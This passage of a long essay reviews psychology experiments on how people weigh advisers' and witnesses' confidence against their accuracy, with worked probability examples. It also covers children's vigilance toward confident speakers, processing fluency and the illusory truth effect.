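(18 × 0.10² + 6 × 0.90²) / 24 = 0.21

The moderate adviser was slightly better overall, but a student who judged the forecasts one at a time would have seen the extreme adviser do better three times out of four. The students also made no forecasts of their own and apparently earned nothing for choosing well, so they had little reason to track how accurate each adviser was.

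The third experiment suggested that students who enjoy thinking liked the extreme adviser more. This fits poorly with Petty and Cacioppo's account, in which people use a cue like confidence to avoid the effort of thinking.

### Witnesses who turn out to be wrong

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments by Tenney and her colleagues on what happens when a confident source makes an obvious mistake. In one, 48 students read a transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure of his testimony or admitted to being uncertain. Half of them also learned that the witness had made an error, putting a campus thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. Students who weren't told of an error found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one, but those who were told found him less credible. A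 prosecution witness who was wrong but had admitted uncertainty led to as many guilty verdicts as a confident witness who had made no error, though with only about 12 students per version, the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference in verdicts.

In the other experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. Participants believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. Participants then found the hesitant witness more credible.

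This reversal is what a careful reasoner might arrive at. Suppose that half of the witnesses who sound sure are honest about it and right 95% of the time, and the other half are bluffers who always sound sure and are right 50% of the time. Witnesses who sound unsure are all honest and are right 60% of the time. A witness who sounds sure then has about a 73% chance of being right, well ahead of the hesitant witness's 60%. Now both make an error. An honest, confident witness errs 5% of the time and a bluffer 50%, so the odds are 10 to 1 that the confident witness is a bluffer, and the chance that his other testimony is right drops to

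(1/11) × 0.95 + (10/11) × 0.50 ≈ 0.54

The hesitant witness stays at 60%, because she never claimed to be reliable and people already expected her to err fairly often.

After two later experiments, again with opposing witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun and colleagues concluded that people judged credibility by how well a witness's confidence matched their accuracy, and that neither explained credibility by itself. The ability to judge this match seems to develop late. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that five- and six-year-olds considered an informant's confidence and accuracy, but only adults considered how well confidence predicted accuracy.

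### Guessing people's weight

The students in Price and Stone's study kept preferring an overconfident adviser even though they could see his results, while Tenney's participants turned against an overconfident witness after one mistake. Sah and colleagues suspected that the findings differed because the witness's mistake was much easier to notice, so they ran an experiment in which they controlled how easily participants could learn whether the adviser was right.

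In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten people from photographs of the head and shoulders. Participants spread their probability over ten-pound bands, so someone might put 80% on 160–169 pounds and 20% on the next band up. Each had one adviser, who they believed had seen full-body photographs. The adviser was either confident (95% sure on average) or unsure (30%), and on the first five photographs he was either always right or always off by two to four bands. After each photograph, participants received free feedback giving the true weight. In the second study, with 377 people and five photographs, one group received the same free feedback. The table shows how participants who received free feedback rated their advisers' credibility.

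| Adviser | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

The confident adviser who was wrong came last in both studies, as Tenney's account predicts. That account also implies that people should mark down an adviser who is right but unsure, since his confidence matches his accuracy just as poorly. But accuracy mattered far more than calibration, and people marked him down only slightly. In the second study, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

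Participants penalized the adviser for confident errors in what they said about him, but not in how they used his advice. On the last five photographs of the first study, the adviser gave his estimate without a confidence level and participants received no feedback. They moved their estimates 84% of the way toward his if he had been right before and 54% if he had been wrong, and his earlier confidence made no detectable difference. They may have moved more than halfway toward an adviser who had just been wrong five times in a row because he had supposedly seen the whole body, while they had seen only a face.

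The second study had two more groups. One received no feedback, and the other could buy feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket. The table shows the average weight of advice in each condition.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free (120 people) | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None (131 people) | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For one lottery ticket (126 people) | 0.77 | 0.54 |

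With free feedback, participants followed accurate advisers much more than inaccurate ones (0.82 against 0.53), and confidence had no statistically significant effect. Without feedback, participants could not observe accuracy, so, as expected, it made no difference (0.77 against 0.79), but confidence had a large effect.

Sah and colleagues analyzed the three conditions separately, so they did not directly test whether feedback shrinks the effect of confidence on advice taking. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the effect's drop from 0.33 to 0.09 is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The change for the credibility ratings is about three standard errors, so the evidence that feedback changes people's opinion of a confident adviser is stronger than the evidence that it changes how much they follow his advice.

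A weight of 0.93 is reasonable for a participant who takes the adviser at his word. Her best guess is the average of the bands, weighted by their probabilities. If she had guessed 150 pounds and the adviser is 95% sure of 170, she could put 95% on 170 and leave 5% on 150, which gives 169 and a weight of 0.95. By the same rule the unsure adviser would get a weight of 0.30, but participants gave him 0.60. They therefore trusted the confident adviser about as much as his claim warranted, and gave the unsure one too much weight. Some of the excess makes sense, because a person who is 30% sure of one band probably thinks the neighboring bands are likely too. Participants could not have known that the researchers had made the percentages meaningless.

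Participants rated a confident and accurate adviser at 3.54 without feedback and at 4.41 when they could see that he was right, but they moved about equally far toward his estimates in both cases. Without feedback, they seem to have used his advice almost as if they knew he was right, but to have been more cautious when rating him.

### Paying to check an adviser

When participants had to give up a ticket to get feedback, 53% of those with an unsure adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Out of five opportunities, participants with an unsure adviser bought feedback 1.58 times on average, and those with a confident adviser 0.63 times. People were therefore less likely to check confident advisers, even though those advisers' errors would mislead them more.

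Whether this was careless depends on what the feedback was worth. A participant earned two tickets for putting all her probability on the right band and lost one for putting it all on a wrong band. If she has seen the adviser's manner on one photograph and is deciding whether to pay for feedback on the next, she has three more photographs on which to use what she learns. For simplicity, we can assume that an adviser is either always right or always wrong, his stated confidence is the chance that he is always right, and her own cautious guesses earn nothing on average.

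She will follow the confident adviser unless feedback shows that he is unreliable. There is a 5% chance of that, and it would save her one ticket on each of three photographs, so feedback about him is worth 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 tickets. Without feedback, she would ignore the unsure adviser, because following him loses tickets on average. But there is a 30% chance that feedback shows he is reliable and earns her two tickets on each of three photographs, so feedback about him is worth 0.30 × 6 = 1.8 tickets. If checking an adviser requires giving up one ticket, she should check only the unsure one.

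Participants tended to follow this rule, but 47% never checked an unsure adviser. The calculation also assumes that the adviser's confidence is justified, and someone who reasons this way will rarely discover when it isn't. Among participants who bought no feedback, those with a confident adviser moved twice as far as those with an unsure one (0.83 against 0.42). Confidence made no difference among those who bought feedback, but they chose to buy it, so they may have been more skeptical to begin with.

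These results partly reconcile the earlier ones. The size of the adviser's error probably matters too. An adviser whose 95% confidence was justified would be wrong five times in a row about three times in ten million. A forecaster whose 90% confidence was justified would get 18 or fewer of 24 stocks right about 3% of the time, and a student would have to count the correct forecasts to notice even that discrepancy.

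### When confidence reflects knowledge

Most people, unlike these scripted advisers, don't choose their confidence at random. The term "confidence heuristic" comes from a 1995 theoretical paper by Thomas and McFadyen, who assumed that people usually sound as sure as their information warrants. On that assumption, two people who want the same outcome do well to go along with whichever of them is more confident.

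Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested this in three experiments with pairs of participants and real money. In the first, 56 students tried to pick a suspect out of nine photographs. Each partner had a computer-generated likeness that the other could not see. On most trials, one likeness strongly resembled the suspect and the other resembled nobody in particular. The partners talked for up to two minutes and then chose separately. They earned 40 pence each if both picked the suspect, 20 pence each if both picked the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

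Partners with the good likeness were more confident than those with the poor one (70 against 57 out of 100), and pairs settled on their choice about twice as often (61% of trials against 32%). Participants with the poor likeness found the suspect 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner, compared with 7% for people in a pilot study who had only the poor likeness. People with the good likeness did slightly worse after talking (66%) than their counterparts in the pilot study, who worked alone (73%).

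The other two experiments used a simpler task, deciding which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. Pairs chose the answer that the stronger evidence favored on 86% and 85% of trials. These figures overstate the effect of persuasion, because a person guessing between two shapes will be right half the time. Still, the pilot results suggest that both partners would have picked that answer on about 48% of trials without talking, so the rise to 86% is large.

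In the last experiment, some pairs sat face to face and others sent instant messages. Pulford and colleagues had expected messaging to do worse, since it hides tone and expression, but found no detectable difference. A simpler signal was who suggested an answer first. The better-informed partner did so on 73% of trials, and people who went first were more persuasive whether their evidence was strong or weak. Dominant people were also more persuasive when their evidence was weak, so pairs sometimes favored the less-informed partner.

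Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence rather than confidence itself, so part of the persuasion may have come from speed or from good reasons ("the ears are quite long on my picture"). The payments also rewarded agreement itself, and a partner with poor evidence lost little by giving in. But the experiments show that cooperating people often reveal how much they know through how sure they sound. The theory applies only to people with common interests, and a patient can't assume that a surgeon who earns more when he operates shares theirs.

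### Experts who express doubt

In experiments reported in 2010, Karmarkar and Tormala found that non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty, while experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty. This may be because surprise makes people pay attention, and people are more surprised to hear doubt from a renowned surgeon than from a beginner.

Other researchers repeated the second experiment, which concerned a restaurant recommendation, with a larger sample of 1,018 people and did not reproduce the finding. Certainty made the recommendation more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations when it came from an expert and by 0.10 when it came from a non-expert, though the effect for non-experts could be due to chance. The difference between experts and non-experts was in the opposite direction from the original, but it could easily be due to chance too. For both kinds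 of source together, the effect was 0.18, which means that a random person who read a confident recommendation would be more persuaded than a random person who read an uncertain one about 55% of the time.

That is much less than in the weight-guessing task without feedback, where the effect of confidence on advice taking was roughly half a standard deviation. The gap between 95% and 30% sure is very large, and participants in that task had almost no other information to use. Readers of a restaurant review can draw on what they already know about restaurants.

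In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless a forecaster could reasonably be sure. The pattern held for financial advice, product performance and sports results, all of which are hard to predict. This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's hint that people who enjoy thinking prefer the extreme adviser, but people who enjoy thinking aren't necessarily good at catching their own mistakes.

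### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

An experiment that compares only a confident adviser with one who is "not sure" can't show whether people dislike uncertainty or ignorance. Someone who says "I'm not sure whether it will rain" may know little about the weather. "There's a 70% chance of rain" also expresses uncertainty, but it can be the best forecast anyone could give.

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) distinguished an adviser's lack of confidence from uncertainty in the advice itself. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. In most of the studies they then rated the advice, and in two they chose between advisers. Participants judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favorably than confident ones, but they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, stating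 a numerical probability or calling one outcome "more likely" than another. When choosing, most picked an adviser who included such uncertainty over one who claimed certainty. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes an exception: people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added the word "probably." Perhaps they hear "probably" as a hedge but assume a figure like "70%" was calculated.

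Later experiments measured reliance as well as approval. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that participants were more inclined to use an adviser's forecast instead of their own when it came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. The tendency appeared in all but one study, though it was not always statistically significant. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) draws a related distinction, in that advisers seem more credible when they describe the facts as certain than when they describe themselves as certain.

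Koetke and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because readers in their study believed a scientist's research less after she explained its limits. The two findings are compatible because people can approve of advice without being sure of its conclusion. Someone can think "70% chance of rain" is an excellent forecast and still be less sure of rain than if the forecaster had promised it. If a surgeon says that an operation helps 70 patients in 100, his patient will probably still respect him but may decline the operation.

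Scientists' doubts often reach the public through journalists. Gustafson and Rice cite research in which caveats in press releases led to more caveats in news stories, which suggests that reporters pass on at least some of the uncertainty.

### Why advisers overstate

An adviser has an obvious reason to sound sure if his client will never learn the truth. In the study by Sah and colleagues, raising an adviser's stated confidence from 30% to 95% increased his influence by half, whether he was right or wrong. Exaggerating may benefit him even if clients discover some errors. If he is wrong 40% of the time and the client discovers one error in ten, he will be caught only 4% of the times he exaggerates. Exaggerating would then hurt him on average only if being caught harmed him more than 25 times as much as sounding sure helped him.

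Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had participants try to sell their advice. The sellers were overconfident, and overconfidence helped them sell. They were more overconfident when they competed for customers than when each was paired with a single customer. Competition usually pushes sellers to offer what buyers want, but buyers of advice can see confidence before they pay and accuracy only afterwards.

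If advisers overstate their confidence only because clients reward it, they should stop when clients punish it. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested this with 216 people who made ten predictions about whether a stock's price would be above a certain level. Half were advisers, who earned a raffle ticket each time a client paid to see their prediction. The others made the same predictions in private. The client was an algorithm based on the choices of real people. On the first prediction, each extra percentage point of confidence raised an adviser's odds of being hired by 5%, so claiming 95% instead of 60% multiplied the odds by about 5.5. After that, extra confidence no longer raised the odds, and each extra point lowered them by 5% after a wrong prediction.

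Participants were 81% confident on average and right 53% of the time. Advisers were more overconfident than people who predicted in private, by about a third of a standard deviation, and remained so on the tenth prediction, after repeated punishment. Unlike the advisers, the private group became somewhat less confident after an error, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.085).

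The punishment was real but hard to notice. A typical adviser who lowered his confidence by a standard deviation, about 14 points, improved his chance of being hired by 11%, and ten noisy rounds may be too few to learn that. Van Zant also paid no one for accuracy, since the private group earned a raffle entry just for finishing. The result shows that overconfidence can persist under mild punishment, but not that it would persist under severe punishment, such as a surgeon losing his license. Van Zant concludes from three further experiments and a survey of professional advisers that advisers deliberately exaggerate their confidence to look competent. He found that they did so when others would judge their competence and when looking competent served their interests, and that neither self-deception nor a wish to be helpful explained it.

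### How far following confidence is an error

Even a sincere expert's confidence can be a poor guide. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, 2010) found that lawyers were overconfident in predicting how their cases would turn out. Asking them to list reasons why they might fall short of their goals did not help. Lawyers with more years of experience were no better calibrated, so a client would have been wrong to assume that the more experienced of these lawyers had learned when to be sure.

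Confidence can also be informative at first and then change. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how, in the past, a witness might hesitantly pick someone from a police lineup that contained only suspects, then hear from the officer that she had made the right choice. She would be more confident the next time she was asked, and by the trial she would sincerely identify the defendant with high confidence. The jury would treat that confidence as evidence from her memory, even though much of it came from the officer.

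These cases suggest that the confidence heuristic can be a reasonable way to judge accuracy. The jurors could reasonably have inferred accuracy from confidence if they had heard the witness at the lineup, and Pulford's pairs earned more money by making that inference. In the weight-guessing task, participants had no reason to suspect that the percentages were arbitrary, and they mostly stopped relying on confidence when they could see results for free. The inference misleads people when speakers profit from sounding sure and nobody finds out who was right.

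The more avoidable error is failing to look for better evidence when it is easy to get. A lottery ticket was a substantial price in the experiment, but a patient can ask a surgeon how his last hundred knee operations turned out with only slight awkwardness. If his certainty makes her feel that she needn't ask, it does more harm than if it only swayed her choice.

She can also compare how confident a surgeon is on one question with how confident he is on others. Some people habitually sound surer than others, so a difference in confidence between two surgeons partly reflects temperament. Comparing one surgeon's answers with each other removes that difference. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a verbal learning study in which confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.48 on average across each person's own answers, though they doubted that this would carry over to eyewitness testimony. If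 the surgeon is certain about the diagnosis, fairly sure about the operation and unsure how soon she will walk without pain, she learns more from his certainty about the diagnosis than she would if he were certain of everything.

Palmeira and Heath found that forecasters appeared more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. An adviser who knows this can vary his confidence just to seem more expert.

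## Repeated advice and learning who is accurate

A patient who has seen the same surgeon for ten years can judge him by more than his manner at the first appointment, because he has told her dozens of things and she has been able to check some of them. In the weight-guessing task, people who saw the true weights mostly stopped treating an adviser's confidence as enough reason to follow him. But patients rarely learn the right answers so directly, and it is less obvious how anyone could learn who is accurate without them.

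### Using one's own answers as a check

Pescetelli and Yeung, in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people use their own opinions in place of the missing feedback. Suppose the patient is 95% sure that a medicine she has taken for years causes drowsiness, and she asks a new doctor whether it does. She would estimate a 95% chance that he is right if he says yes and a 5% chance if he says no. When she is only guessing on a yes-or-no question, she would put his chance of being right at 50% whatever he answers, so she learns nothing about his accuracy. She can estimate his accuracy by averaging these chances over many questions. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

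A cruder rule is to count how often the doctor agrees with her. If she is right with probability a, he is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If she is right 70% of the time, a doctor who is right 80% of the time will agree with her on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree with her on 54%. The better doctor still agrees with her more often, but a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. If she is right only half the time, both doctors will agree with her half the time and she can't tell them apart.

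Taking her confidence into account restores most of the difference, because it helps identify the questions on which her own answer is a good test of the doctors' accuracy. The last column of the table shows roughly how many questions she would have to ask each doctor for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

| What she counts | Doctor who is right 80% of the time | Doctor who is right 60% of the time | Questions per doctor |
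|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, with feedback | 80% | 60% | 40 |
| Agreement when she is 95% sure, and rightly so | 77% | 59% | 50 |
| Agreement on all questions, when she is right 70% of the time | 62% | 54% | 300 |

Knowing some of the answers is therefore almost as good as being told all of them, provided that she knows which ones she knows.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea with 46 people. On each of 500 rounds, two boxes of dots flashed for about a sixth of a second. Participants said which box held more dots and how sure they were, usually heard from one of four advisers, and then answered again. A computer adjusted the difficulty so that each participant's first answers were right about 70% of the time. Two of the advisers were right on 80% of rounds and two on 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback.

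Both groups moved further toward the accurate advisers, and also toward advisers who were always right when they said "I'm sure". Feedback made no detectable difference to either preference, though with 23 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

### Advisers who share one's mistakes

The formula assumes that the patient's errors are independent of her doctor's. If both believe a popular but false theory about joints, she will count his mistake in his favor because he agrees with her.

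Pescetelli and Yeung built such advisers for a second experiment, also with 46 people. In every ten rounds, a participant could expect to get seven right and three wrong. One adviser backed an average of 5.5 of the seven right answers and 2.5 of the three wrong ones, so he agreed with the participant eight times out of ten but was right only six times. Another also backed 5.5 of the right answers but only 0.5 of the wrong ones, so he agreed six times and was right eight times. Of the other two advisers, one was high on both accuracy and agreement and the other was low on both.

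Without feedback, participants rated the agreeing advisers as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Agreement also had the larger effect on how much they used the advice, though accurate advisers influenced them slightly more than less accurate ones did (p = 0.05). When participants received feedback on their mistakes, accuracy became the stronger influence, but they still followed agreeing advisers more than equally accurate ones who disagreed more often.

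An adviser who usually agreed with participants had more influence even on the rounds where he disagreed, so participants had formed an opinion of him as a source. Their preference was therefore more than a reluctance to accept unwelcome advice.

A third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, tested whether participants' own confidence matters as well as agreement. Three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with the participant equally often overall. The "bias-sharing" adviser agreed more when the participant was right and felt sure, and less when she was right but unsure. An "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and the third adviser's agreement did not depend on her confidence. Without feedback, participants rated the bias-sharing adviser highest, as the theory predicts, but only his lead over the third adviser was statistically significant. The anti-bias adviser came second, although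 the theory predicts he would come last.

When participants received feedback, they rated the anti-bias adviser highest and the bias-sharing adviser lowest. This preference makes sense because support is most useful to someone who is right but doubts it.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated many people judging each other this way. Half of the agents leaned toward one answer and half toward the other. When the agents never learned the truth, they came to trust those who shared their leaning. If they also chose their advisers based on trust, both groups kept their biases. The biases soon faded when agents consulted each other at random or often learned the right answer. Something like an echo chamber can therefore arise even without the group loyalty that Kahan describes. However, the researchers programmed the agents to judge each other this way, and the evidence that people choose their advisers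 this way is weaker.

### Accurate advisers against agreeing ones

Jaquiery, in *Psychology of advisor choice*, asked whom people would consult if they could choose. Participants met two advisers separately, then picked one of them in each later round. Some played the dots game and never got feedback on the advisers. Others estimated when historical events happened between 1900 and 2000, and about half of this group were given the correct dates while getting to know the advisers. The table shows how often participants picked the first adviser named in each row.

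| Choice | Game | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate over inaccurate | Dots | not tested | 57% |
| Accurate over inaccurate | Dates | 67% | 45% |
| Agreeing over disagreeing | Dots | not tested | 61% |
| Agreeing over disagreeing | Dates | 52% | 63% |
| Accurate over agreeing | Dots | not tested | 54% |
| Accurate over agreeing | Dates | 81% | 49% |

The figures of 45%, 49%, 52% and 54% could easily be due to chance. When people received feedback, they chose accurate advisers and showed no preference for those who agreed with them. Without feedback, they preferred an adviser who agreed with them to one who disagreed, but not to one who was accurate.

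The formula would predict players' failure to find the accurate adviser in the dates game (45%). Their own first answers were right only 60% of the time. Over the 14 rounds they had with each adviser, the accurate one would have agreed with them, on average, about 0.5 more times than the inaccurate one, a difference too small to notice. In the dots game, the difference was two or three agreements in about 30 rounds.

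The direct comparison between accuracy and agreement is harder to explain. In the dots game, the agreeing adviser agreed with 80% of participants' answers, whether right or wrong, while the accurate adviser agreed with 80% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones. Even a participant who was always right when she felt sure, and ignored every other round, would have found that both advisers agreed with her 80% of the time. Judging advisers by how often they agree with one's confident answers could therefore at best make the two seem equally good, so it cannot explain a preference for the accurate one. Yet about half of the 50 participants clearly preferred one adviser, and they were split fairly evenly between the two.

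Some people may have wanted to hear something new. Several players in the dates game mentioned afterwards that the agreeing adviser tended to repeat their own answer, and someone who notices this has little reason to ask him, however competent he seems. Jaquiery also offered participants a choice between the bias-sharing and anti-bias advisers. In an online experiment, 50 people picked the bias-sharing adviser 47% of the time, and there was only weak evidence of the predicted preference in a smaller laboratory study. Jaquiery concludes that confidence-weighted agreement is unlikely to be the main factor in whom people choose.

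These experiments were small, with the 81% coming from 19 people and the 49% from 14. In two of the dots experiments, participants picked whichever adviser was at the top of the screen about 65% of the time, a stronger preference than any they showed for accuracy or agreement. The dates game kept each adviser in the same place throughout, so position may have affected those figures too. But the placement was the same with and without feedback, so position alone can't explain the rise from 49% to 81%.

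### What people learn when they see the answers

Feedback teaches people which adviser is right more often, but it may not teach them how well an adviser's confidence predicts accuracy. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, had 60 people watch two invented players look for an alien in one of two pictures. For 120 rounds, participants saw each player's answer and confidence, and where the alien was. They then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures, relying on the two players, who always disagreed.

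When the players had been equally confident but one had been right more often, participants learned this well. They followed the more accurate player even when he was up to about 13 percentage points less sure than the other, close to the 15 points that the players' records justified. Ninety percent said they would rather work with him in future.

In other pairs, the two players were equally accurate, but one understated his chances. When he said he was 65% sure, he was as likely to be right as another player who said 80%, so participants should have followed him even when he sounded somewhat less certain. Instead, they slightly favored the player who expressed more confidence, and 77% preferred to work with that player. When one of the players was overconfident, participants on average treated his stated confidence as accurate, though they varied widely.

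Stanciu and Fiser point out that advisers in the weight-guessing task were always right or always wrong, so participants had nothing to gain from tracking how confidence related to accuracy. In this study, participants would have earned more by tracking that relationship, but few did. Similarly, a patient may learn over the years that her two surgeons are equally good and still choose the one who sounds more confident.

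First impressions can also persist despite a long record of mistakes. In a summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Yuan Chang Leong and Jamil Zaki describe three experiments in which people predicted the price of an invented stock with the help of financial advisers. The advisers performed above, at or below chance. Participants consistently overestimated them, although they met each one many times.

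Leong and Zaki fitted models of learning to the participants' choices and found that the overestimation had two sources: people expected too much of the advisers at the start, and they gave too little weight to results that contradicted what they already believed. Neither was enough to produce the overestimation alone. Suppose an investor starts out expecting an adviser to be right 75% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen him get six predictions right and two wrong. He then gets 20 of the next 40 right. If she counts every result, her estimate falls to 26/48, or 54%, and her early optimism has almost gone. If she overlooks half of his errors, it is 26/38, or 68%. An investor who starts at 50% and discounts results that contradict her beliefs will drift up or down depending on whether the adviser's first predictions happen to be right, so a group of such investors would not be too optimistic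 on average.

In the second experiment, giving participants accurate information about each adviser at the start removed the bias. In the third, showing them star ratings from people who had already done the task made it worse. The raters had also overestimated the advisers, and averaging their ratings could not cancel an error they all shared. The new participants started with these inflated ratings and became more optimistic than the raters had been. Leong and Zaki recommend publishing how often advisers have been right, which would give clients information similar to what participants received in the second experiment.

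### Confidence and accuracy in childhood

Young children depend on what others tell them about almost everything, so epistemic vigilance would be most useful to them if it developed early. Birch, Severson and Baimel, in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (2020), review evidence that children use confidence as a cue from an early age. Two-year-olds are more likely to imitate someone who looks confident, and four-year-olds prefer a speaker who says she "knows" something to one who says she "thinks" it.

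A better test of children's vigilance than whether they follow confident people is whether they stop when confidence and accuracy conflict. In an experiment by Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, one speaker confidently made false claims, such as that whales live in the ground, while another hesitantly gave the right answers. Each then gave a different name for an unfamiliar animal, one confidently and the other hesitantly, as before. Four-year-olds chose between the names at random, while five-year-olds preferred the name given by the hesitant but accurate speaker.

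Those children already knew where whales live. Birch and colleagues tested whether children could also recognize unjustified confidence from the situation. They showed 502 children aged 3 to 12 videos of two women saying which animal was pictured inside a closed box. One woman was certain and the other unsure. In some videos both women had looked inside, and in the others neither had, so the certain woman's confidence was baseless. In a pilot, children defended her ("She must have peeked inside before"), so the researchers told children that both women's answers were wrong.

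The women then confidently gave different names for new animals. Five- and six-year-olds sided with the previously certain woman 57% of the time if she had looked in the boxes and 48% if she had not. Three- and four-year-olds made no distinction, and children aged seven and over made only a small one (55% against 51%). The effect was clearer when children said which woman was smarter. On that question, it appeared just before age five and grew with age. But the children's answers depended about as much on which of the two women played the confident part as on whether the confident woman had looked.

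In a second experiment, with 84 children aged four to eight, both women were certain but only one had looked. Children preferred to learn new names from the one who had looked, by odds of about 1.3 to 1. In a third experiment, both women were hesitant, and even seven- and eight-year-olds did not credit the one who had good reason to be unsure.

Children thus seem to distrust baseless confidence several years before they value justified doubt. This would help explain why adults in Tenney and colleagues' experiments gave a witness credit for having been unsure about something she got wrong, but five- and six-year-olds did not. In a study by Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil, one person gave an exact number for the leaves in the world and another said nobody could know it. Only children over nine chose the second person as the better expert. Birch and colleagues object that even these children may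 only have been avoiding the absurd answer.

So only some of the checks involved in vigilance develop early. Their early development doesn't establish Sperber and Mercier's claim that evolution supplied them. By the age of five, a child has heard adults make many confident mistakes about things she could see for herself, and may have learned the checks from those mistakes.

### Testing an expert on familiar questions

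The five-year-olds who knew about whales and the adults who were sure about the dots could judge a source without feedback because they already knew some of the answers. Otherwise, people need to see results promptly and clearly, and even then they may need to see many results, as the investors did.

The knee patient could apply this by asking her surgeon about something she knows well, such as a condition she has lived with for years. She would learn a lot from a wrong answer. If a good surgeon gets such a question right 99% of the time and a poor one 95%, a single error multiplies the odds that he is poor by five. She would learn much less from right answers, because nearly every surgeon can give them. Five in a row would only raise the odds that he is good from even to about 1.2 to 1. She may still conclude that he knows his subject, and trust his advice about the operation more than those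 odds justify.

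## Experiments on fluent and clear presentation

The psychologist Brian Scholl once listened to two colleagues on a video call, the public broadcaster WUFT (2025) reports. He almost always agreed with one of them, but that day the man's old laptop made his voice sound tinny, and his comments seemed less compelling than usual. Scholl usually disagreed with the other colleague, who was speaking from a home recording studio, but this time Scholl kept thinking that he seemed right.

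Processing fluency is the ease with which people read, hear or understand a message. Wänke and Hansen review evidence in *Relative Processing Fluency* (2015) that people like things more, and find statements truer, when they can take them in easily. The usual explanation is that people feel the ease without knowing where it comes from. A claim that takes little effort to understand seems familiar and therefore true, and the person making it seems knowledgeable. A patient who strains to hear her surgeon over a bad phone line may mistake the strain for doubt about his advice.

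"Fluent" can mean that a message is easy to perceive (large print, a good microphone), that it is easy to understand (short words, a clear order), or that the speaker delivers it smoothly. A presentation often has one of these qualities without the others. The knee patient might hear every word of a polished talk on cartilage and understand none of it, or easily follow a surgeon who stammers. Unlike a good microphone, a clear explanation may be evidence of surgical expertise, because it could be hard to give without understanding the operation.

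### Legible statements

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, had 229 students judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half of the statements named well-known cities and half named obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen in colors that were either easy to read (blue or red) or somewhat harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). Students called the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder-to-read ones about as often as chance.

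The effect of color contrast on how true people find a statement was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and it may not be real. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments on contrast, which also tested whether ease matters most when it comes as a surprise, as when a clear statement follows several faint ones. Neither the contrast nor the surprise affected how true people found the statements. People did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made reading easier. Perhaps readers didn't notice the difference, or noticed it and correctly attributed it to the pale letters. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than earlier researchers had thought.

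### Repeated statements

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect on belief, the illusory truth effect, is much better established. In the standard experiment, participants read or hear a list of trivia statements. Later they rate the truth of statements on a second list, half of which come from the first.

A 2010 meta-analysis put the effect at 0.50 standard deviations when researchers compared repeated statements with new ones, and at 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, planned to update those figures but decided that the old papers contained too little information. Of the 51 studies in the meta-analysis, 23 gave no standard deviations, so it used estimates based on the other studies. Henderson and colleagues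 also suspect that the published effects are too large, because journals prefer positive results.

*An overview of TED*, a regularly updated analysis of open data, uses participants' individual answers and so avoids the problem of missing figures. The database covers 12,002 people in 56 studies, and the analysis gives an effect of 0.70. However, the database includes only studies whose researchers shared their data, and these may not be typical.

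An effect of 0.70 here means that repetition raises ratings by about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It sounds larger because it is measured against the differences between people's average ratings, which are small (a standard deviation of roughly 10 points). When people can answer only "true" or "false", the estimates imply that a typical person calls a typical new statement true about 50% of the time and a repeated one about 65%. The effect also varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of 10 points around the average of 8. If it follows a bell curve, about one person in five finds repeated statements slightly less believable than new ones.

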